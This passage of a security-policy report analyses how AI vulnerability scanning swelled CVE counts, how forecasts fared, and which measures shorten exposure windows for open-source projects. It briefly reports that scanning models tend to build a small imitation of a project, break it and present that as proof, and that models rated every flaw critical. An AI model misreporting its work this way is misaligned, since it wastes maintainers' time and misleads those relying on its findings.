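| June | 5,498 | 7,952 |
| July | 5,761 | 9,761 |
| August | 5,499 | 10,536 |

Gamblin's explanation for the early growth was sound. GitHub had assigned CVE numbers to old advisories, and its count for January to April rose from 785 to 4,313 in a year. VulnCheck's rose from 26 to 837. Those records described already known flaws. Gamblin expected such growth to slow, but the AI programmes began in April and May, and Josh Bressers of VulnCheck now attributes most of the increase to AI. Anthropic accounts for only 442 records, about 0.5% of the year's total, so a forecaster who tracked only Glasswing would have missed nearly all of the increase.

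The most quoted comparison also contains an error. Gamblin wrote, and Salivio repeated, that CVE records were running 46.3% above FIRST's forecast, but the baseline was 43,757 for the year, not FIRST's published median of 59,427. A third of that median is 19,809, and the actual count for the first four months was 20,293. FIRST's February forecast was therefore about 2% too low through April, though it failed afterwards.

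For 2027 FIRST's February announcement has a median of 51,018. At the autumn's pace, the count will pass that by early April.

### What the NCSC expected

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. The forecast uses fixed phrases from a British government scale, each standing for a range of probabilities, and contains no counts.

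| Judgement for the period to 2027 | Phrase and meaning | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI increases attacks on known flaws in systems without the fix | Almost certainly (95% or more) | Correct |
| Attackers improve existing methods and don't invent new ones | Highly likely (80–90%) | Correct so far |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lag | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | No agreed measure |
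| Somebody develops fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish | Unlikely (25–35%) | Arguable |
| Everyone has access to AI for defence | Remote chance (5% or less) | Has not happened |

The first two agree with what the NCSC saw in November 2026, when it called the new attacks faster and cheaper but not novel. The NCSC was partly assessing its own work, but GreyNoise's account of the PaperCut campaign supports its assessment.

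PaperCut is also hard to classify under the fourth judgement, since AI agents did most of the work in that attack. The NCSC was thinking of "advanced" attacks, and exploiting two public flaws in a printing program may not qualify. Because the document does not define the threshold, two honest people could settle the question differently, and both could have predicted the PaperCut campaign quite badly.

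The NCSC's judgement most relevant to small projects has held up best. The agency was almost certain of a "digital divide" between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. But such a divide already existed in 2025, and the statement was so broad that it could hardly have failed. Counting broad statements like this as successes makes a forecaster's record look better than it is.

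### Three mistakes, with numbers

The most common mistake is to treat reported flaws as exploitable ones. At curl's rate of 11% to 16%, six to eight of the volunteers' 52 waiting reports describe a vulnerability. If attackers use about 1.3% of vulnerabilities, the expected number of known attacks from the whole backlog is about 0.1. Talos counted 975 advisories in Microsoft's September update, of which attackers had used three, and 1,415 in October's, of which they had used one. According to Trend Micro (2026), the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved as the number of flaws has grown.

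Gamblin went further and concluded that the volume of records does not measure the burden they create. Only 0.6% to 0.7% of the extra records from GitHub and VulnCheck met a threshold for urgent action, meaning that attackers were already exploiting the flaw or that EPSS, a public scoring system, gave it more than a 10% chance of being exploited within a month. That is a good reason for a company not to panic about updates, but it doesn't apply to the maintainers, who had to read all of the reports to find out which ones were urgent.

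The share of flaws that attackers exploit could also change. In August, Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws wasn't growing from year to year. A forecast that assumed this would continue would already be wrong, because by October additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws were up 37%, while all CVE records were up 105%. In November, VulnCheck had 1,363 exploited flaws for the year, compared with 495 for the first half. If it counted both the same way, the monthly pace more than doubled after June.

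The second mistake is to treat projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz as typical. If the volunteers' forecast uses OSS-Fuzz's figures of eight reports a year and a 2-day repair, the backlog disappears and the exposure window shrinks to the 30 days of installation. That may be about right for a well-kept project in OSS-Fuzz. But if there are 5,000 critical projects, as guessed earlier, about three-quarters of them are outside OSS-Fuzz, and people usually want forecasts for those.

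Mixing averages with medians is harder to notice. The volunteers' average window is 58 days, but the median is 30 because in three cases out of four no attacker finds the flaw before the release. In the remaining quarter of cases, the window averages about 140 days. All three numbers are correct, so "the typical window" is ambiguous. Combining sources makes this worse. Subtracting Mandiant's average time to exploit of −7 days from a median installation time of 30 days gives a window of 37 days, which doesn't describe any particular flaw or machine.

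### Questions that public records can settle

These five have a named source and a date. The probabilities are rough judgements based on the figures above.

1. Will CVE.ICU show more than 117,673 CVE records for 2026 on 31 January 2027? About 85%. The count needs to grow by about 420 a day from mid-November, and it was growing by 560, but organisations publish less over Christmas.

2. Will maintainers have patched at least 20% of the flaws that Anthropic has reported, according to the last update of its disclosure dashboard before 1 July 2027? About 15%. At the present pace the share will be 14%. Anthropic could raise it without a single new patch by withdrawing false reports, as it did in November. VulnCheck also found, after five months, that the published findings did not match other public records, so the question should use the dashboard's own totals even if somebody disputes them.

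3. Will VulnCheck report a median of less than 60 days from CVE record to first attack for the first half of 2027, in a report published by 30 September 2027? About 60%. The latest median was 80 days, and late CVE records would push it down further.

4. Will OSS-Fuzz's public code repository list more than 1,500 projects on 31 December 2027? About 15%. Recent growth leads to around 1,400, so a higher number would suggest that AI has made joining much easier. It would say nothing about whether anybody reads the reports.

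5. Will curl publish fewer CVE records in 2027 than in 2026, according to its own list on 31 January 2028? About 45%. This is the nearest thing to a public test of the finite-stock argument. curl has raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which could lower the number by itself, so a forecaster should also check whether the count of high-severity flaws has fallen.

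## Choosing measures that shorten the exposure window

The paid team, the volunteers and the abandoned project in the forecast had different weak points, so a measure helps a project only if it shortens a delay it faces. The estimates below change one input of the forecast at a time and still assume 5,000 critical projects.

### Paying for maintainers' time

The volunteers fall behind by one report a week, or six hours of work. At an assumed $100 an hour, a $10,000 grant buys about two hours a week for a year. That would cut the backlog at the end of 2027 from 52 reports to 35 and the average window from 58 days to 42. Buying all six hours would cost $31,200 and cut the window to 31 days. A funder with $1 million could give 32 projects the larger sum or 100 projects the smaller one. Added up across projects, the smaller grants would cut nearly twice as many days from the average window, provided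 the maintainers can free up two hours a week.

After Heartbleed, about a dozen technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to the Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative. The initiative funded two full-time developers at OpenSSL, one of its first recipients. The German government's Sovereign Tech Agency instead commissions specific pieces of work, including the audit of PHP that led a developer to the memory flaw behind PHP2Shell in 2024. The audit was worth paying for, but PHP's team then took two years to agree on a fix, and a bigger audit would not have sped that up.

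Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation programme, pays for audits and for security staff inside large projects, and has made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million (Linux Foundation, 2026). The table below gives the 2025 figures as reported by the machine-written news site Machine Herald (2026), which cites the foundation. GitHub's fund, launched in November 2024 (GitHub, *Securing the supply chain at scale*, 2025), gives less to each project. Its results come from GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain*.

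| Programme | Money | Projects | Share of 5,000 | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega, 2025 only | $5.8 million | 14 | 0.3% | 52 flaws fixed, over 60 audits |
| GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund | About $1.9 million | 188 | 3.8% | 191 CVE records and over 600 leaked secrets resolved, from the first 138 projects |
| Patch the Planet | One engineer for a week per project | 70 | 1.4% | 466 fixes merged |
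| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in credits | | | |

Together the first three reach at most 272 projects, or 5.4%. The true number is lower because some projects, including curl, are in more than one programme. Alpha-Omega's 0.3% somewhat understates its reach, because its grants have helped package registries such as PyPI, and a safer registry protects everyone who downloads from it.

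None of these results measures an exposure window. A CVE record means somebody documented a flaw, and GitHub has not compared its projects with similar ones outside the fund. The payment schedule is sensible, though, because it gives maintainers a reason to keep the tools switched on. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, each project gets $6,000 during the three-week training and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, after six and twelve months.

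In March 2026 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million for open-source security. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux kernel developer, warned in the announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem" that AI tools were causing for security teams. He thought overworked maintainers also needed OpenSSF's people to help them process reports. Quintin likewise wants companies to contribute staff as well as cash. They have a good case, since $12.5 million spread over 5,000 projects is $2,500 each, not much more than OpenSSL received in donations in the year before Heartbleed. In 2014 OpenSSL also had paid contracts that nobody was free to carry out.

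The Defender Advantage Fund's credits pay for computing but not for people's time. Grants go to organisations that patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching, or try designs that resist whole classes of attack. Yet Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. In November, no outside firm had reviewed about 31,600 of its candidate findings. If each took the 1.5 to 12 hours that curl spent on a report, checking them at $100 an hour would cost between $5 million and $38 million. Credits can pay for this work only to the extent that models can do the checking.

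### What finders owe maintainers

The volunteers' queue would also stop growing if one report in three never reached them. Their window would shrink to about 31 days, the same as with the $31,200 grant, and the finders, who usually have more money, would pay.

CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other cloud software, has published fairly strict guidance for people who scan code with AI. They should first read the project's threat model, which sets out the attacks the software is supposed to withstand. Then they should demonstrate the flaw on the real software, write and test a fix, and have a person review everything before sending it. The demonstration must use the real software because models tend to write a small imitation of the project, break that, and present it as proof. Finders also shouldn't file reports automatically, because a flaw that isn't worth their own time probably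 isn't worth the maintainer's.

Patch the Planet comes close to meeting this standard. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers help write the patches and review the findings before maintainers see them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week the engineers proposed 64 changes to 19 projects and that maintainers merged 37. The firm's later running total lists 2,036 potential bugs. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466, and fixes for another 213 were waiting for review. The other 1,357 had no fix listed, although the total includes reports closed during triage.

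A third of the potential bugs had a fix, but nearly a third of those fixes were still waiting to be merged, so 23% of the potential bugs had a merged fix. For the Anthropic reports that an outside firm had checked, the patched share was at most 34%, so the comparison doesn't settle whether sending a fix helps. One episode suggests that who receives the report may matter more. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, got eight private reports and wrote and merged all the fixes themselves within hours.

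Maintainers with less time may see it differently. OpenSSF's *Finding And Fixing Bugs in Open Source Software at Scale* reports that an Alpha-Omega grantee, whose tool drafts many of its own fixes, found that maintainers valued them highly for saving time. That is the grantee's impression, however, and PatchBench showed that a wrong patch wastes time.

Trail of Bits gives each selected project one engineer for a full week. Doing that once for 5,000 projects would keep about 110 engineers busy for a year. At $250 an hour, the OpenSSL foundation's old consulting rate, it would cost $50 million.

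#### Pooling duplicates

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, adds that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. At least five industry coalitions formed within two months to handle such surges in reports. In July the American government announced its own, Gold Eagle, which is meant to become a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

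A clearinghouse can merge duplicate reports before a maintainer reads any of them. It also collects unfixed flaws in one place, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. Gold Eagle involves the Department of Defense, and maintainers who know that governments keep some flaws secret for their own use may hesitate to rely on it. Projects can filter out some duplicates without a central store. Trail of Bits found that even simple AI tools do well at comparing a new report with a project's open issues, especially when the tools match the affected lines of code.

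False alarms and inflated severity are harder to remove. Without guidance, models rated everything critical. Project-specific documents helped most. Trail of Bits reports that the security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python encryption libraries, cut false positives dramatically, but gives no figure. Writing a threat model takes a maintainer some hours once, probably the least work of any measure in this section, but it helps only if finders read it.

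#### Slowing down

Anthropic already limits how fast it sends reports. When a maintainer's queue is growing, sending a report sooner doesn't get the flaw fixed sooner, and the finder can use the wait to check the report and move severe flaws to the front. A flaw the finder hasn't reported yet is still as open to attackers as one in the maintainer's inbox. But holding reports back from a project with spare time only lengthens the exposure window, so finders need to ask maintainers how many reports they can handle.

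### Holding back the strongest models

A company that restricts its strongest model delays attackers' access to a comparable one. In the forecast, the arrival of equivalent open-weight models more than doubles the volunteers' exposure window and more than triples the abandoned project's. The abandoned project gains the most from the delay, even though nobody there will use the model.

Anthropic's August announcement described Glasswing as a window for defenders to fix flaws before models like Mythos Preview reached attackers. The window lasted about seven months, if Kimi K3.1 Pro is a fair match for Mythos Preview. Mozilla and other organisations that could repair their own code used the time well. Elsewhere, flaws were found faster than they were fixed. TNW (2026) reported that Glasswing's models found 10,000 critical flaws in one month and that patching could not keep up. By 2 November,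 open-source maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

Critics say the head start mostly went to large firms. depthfirst's *Open Defense Initiative* complains that frontier-level security was "reserved for a handful of companies", though depthfirst sells a competing product. CNCF tells maintainers they can ask for access to restricted models but that not every project will get it. The Atlantic Council objects instead that AI companies may treat volunteers' code as a testing ground and use the flaws they find to win business customers.

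The companies have responded with subsidies. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* that OpenAI is putting $1 billion into cheaper access, with a six-month limit, for teams that defend water systems, power grids and local governments. Those teams mostly run software rather than write it, so the subsidy does little for a library's maintainer. Anthropic's OSS Scanner offers open-source projects free scans by the company's strongest models, but Anthropic designed it for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws.

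A better defence of restricted release is that people often lack the means to fix flaws rather than access to the models that find them. Quincy Castro, the security chief at Chainguard, told Poireault that banks with frontier models had found flaws they were not equipped to fix. The complaint about restricted access is fair for a project like curl, whose team could have made use of Mythos Preview but never got it. For most volunteers, though, access would only add to the flaws waiting to be fixed.

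### Duties for manufacturers

Some of the longest installation delays are in routers, printers and other products whose owners can't update the open-source parts themselves. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for these updates in hardware and software on the EU market that connects to another device or network. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's working life, and that the reporting duty has begun. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* and McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* give the law's other dates.

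| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties, including a software bill of materials |

The duty now in force does little for the first victims, because it applies only once attackers are using a flaw. TechTarget notes that it excludes flaws patched before any attack. Later victims may benefit, since manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours. Such disclosure used to be mostly voluntary, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get Ready*. The duties that could shorten installation delays start about three weeks before the end of 2027. From then on, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must also report it to the component's maintainer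 and share any fix it has written. This is a rare legal limit on free riding, but it will also send maintainers more reports.

The reporting duty also covers open-source stewards, organisations such as foundations that give a project lasting support without selling it. Stewards face no administrative fines, according to Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline*. Individual volunteers who don't sell their software are outside the Act. Manufacturers may still email them asking for paperwork, but the legal duty stays with the manufacturer, and a maintainer can decline.

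Lack of awareness is a more immediate problem. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, a larger share than the year before. Greenbone sells products that help with compliance, but it did not run the survey. The Act has probably not yet changed how these producers ship updates.

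### Safer languages

Of the 95 CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard, 65 (68%) concern programs that read or write outside the memory set aside for them, or that use memory after giving it back. C and C++ leave it to the programmer to prevent these mistakes. Rust prevents most of them before the program runs, and Java and Python check for them while it runs. If two-thirds of the volunteers' reports disappeared, the volunteers would receive one a week and their exposure window would be 31 days.

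The 68% figure is too high for open source in general, because a few large C and C++ projects dominate the list and memory errors are easy to confirm, since the program crashes. The other 30 records include a flaw in wolfSSL that let attackers forge certificates, and a rewrite could have carried that mistake over. Three of the 65 memory flaws were in Suricata and Firecracker, which already use Rust. Such projects can still have memory flaws because programmers can switch off Rust's checks where they need to, and Rust code often works alongside C.

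A full rewrite is also a large job for maintainers who are already short of time, and it introduces new bugs. CNCF suggests looking at the flaws a project has recently fixed and rewriting or retiring only the component where they keep appearing. In an image library, that might be the code that reads one old file format. If hardly anybody still uses the format, deleting the code affects few users and removes its flaws for good.

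### Replacing abandoned packages

Grants and tested fixes don't help a project without a maintainer, because nobody can publish a release. Its users have to move to something else, or somebody has to take over the project. If all the users dropped the abandoned package six months after a friendly finder reported a flaw, attackers would have had the flaw for about 20 days on average, compared with 78 in the forecast's first year.

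That estimate assumes the flaw stays secret. An urgent notice to drop a package because of a serious problem would also show attackers where to look, so a registry should routinely mark packages as unmaintained before anybody finds a flaw. Users then have to replace the package, which may take an afternoon if it is a direct dependency. If it is buried several layers down, they have to wait for other maintainers to act, which can be slow, as it was with Log4Shell.

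Having someone new take over the package spares users the work but recreates the situation that Jia Tan exploited. A company or foundation with known staff is a safer successor than an unknown volunteer. IBM and Red Hat's Project Lightwell works on risky open-source versions for Red Hat's business customers, so it doesn't cover a hobbyist's web server or a school's old printer. A registry or Linux distribution that reassigns a package could at least require a second reviewer for the new owner's first releases.

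### Automatic updates

For the paid team, installation accounts for nearly all of the 10-day window, and automatic updates are the best remedy. Installing updates within two days would cut the window to two days. If the median machine updated within a week, the volunteers' window would fall from 58 days to 35 without any extra work for them.

The same channel also delivers malicious releases. The Atlantic Council describes two self-replicating attacks on package registries, Shai-Hulud in September 2025 and Miasma in June 2026, which spread through maintainers' accounts and publishing tools. In April 2026, an attack on the JavaScript library Axios affected a developer tool at OpenAI and could have let the attackers misuse the certificate that verifies OpenAI's Mac software. Researchers linked that attack to North Korea.

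Waiting a few days before installing a new version gives others time to notice a malicious release, but it also delays every real fix by the same number of days. That delay would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for five weeks. A reasonable compromise is to install security fixes at once and let other updates wait. This works best when a Linux distribution separates the two, because an attacker who controls a project can label anything a security fix.

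CNCF suggests two ways to reduce the risk of updating quickly. Organisations can stay on supported versions, so that each update is small and less likely to break something. They can also use tools such as govulncheck, which checks whether a Go program uses the faulty code, and put off updates that don't affect them.

### Which measure for which project

The figures are the average windows from the forecast, except for the abandoned project, where they are days exposed in the first year.

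| Measure | Delay it acts on | Paid security team | A few responsive volunteers | No active maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for time | Triage and repair | Little effect | Worth doing: 58 to 42 days for $10,000 | Only with a new maintainer |
| Checked reports and pooled duplicates | Waiting for triage | Useful in a flood | First choice: 58 to about 31 days | No effect |
| Tested fix with each report | Repair | Little effect | Useful if a person has checked it | Only if distributors apply it |
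| Restricted release of models | Attackers' own discovery | Little effect | Postpones a rise from 58 to 142 days | Postpones a rise from 78 to 249 days |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Installation in products | Some effect from December 2027 | Some effect from December 2027 | Manufacturer has to fix or replace the part |
| Safer language | Number of flaws | New code and risky parts | The worst component, with outside help | Replace the package instead |
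| Retirement or takeover | Wait for a fix that never comes | Not needed | Plan a successor early | First choice: 78 to about 20 days |
| Automatic updates | Installation | First choice: 10 to 2 days | Worth doing: 58 to 35 days | Nothing to install |

The volunteers could combine measures. If finders removed a third of the reports and the median machine updated within a week, the volunteers' window would be about eight days, shorter than the paid team's current one. Projects can also move to another column without anyone noticing, as xz began to in 2022.
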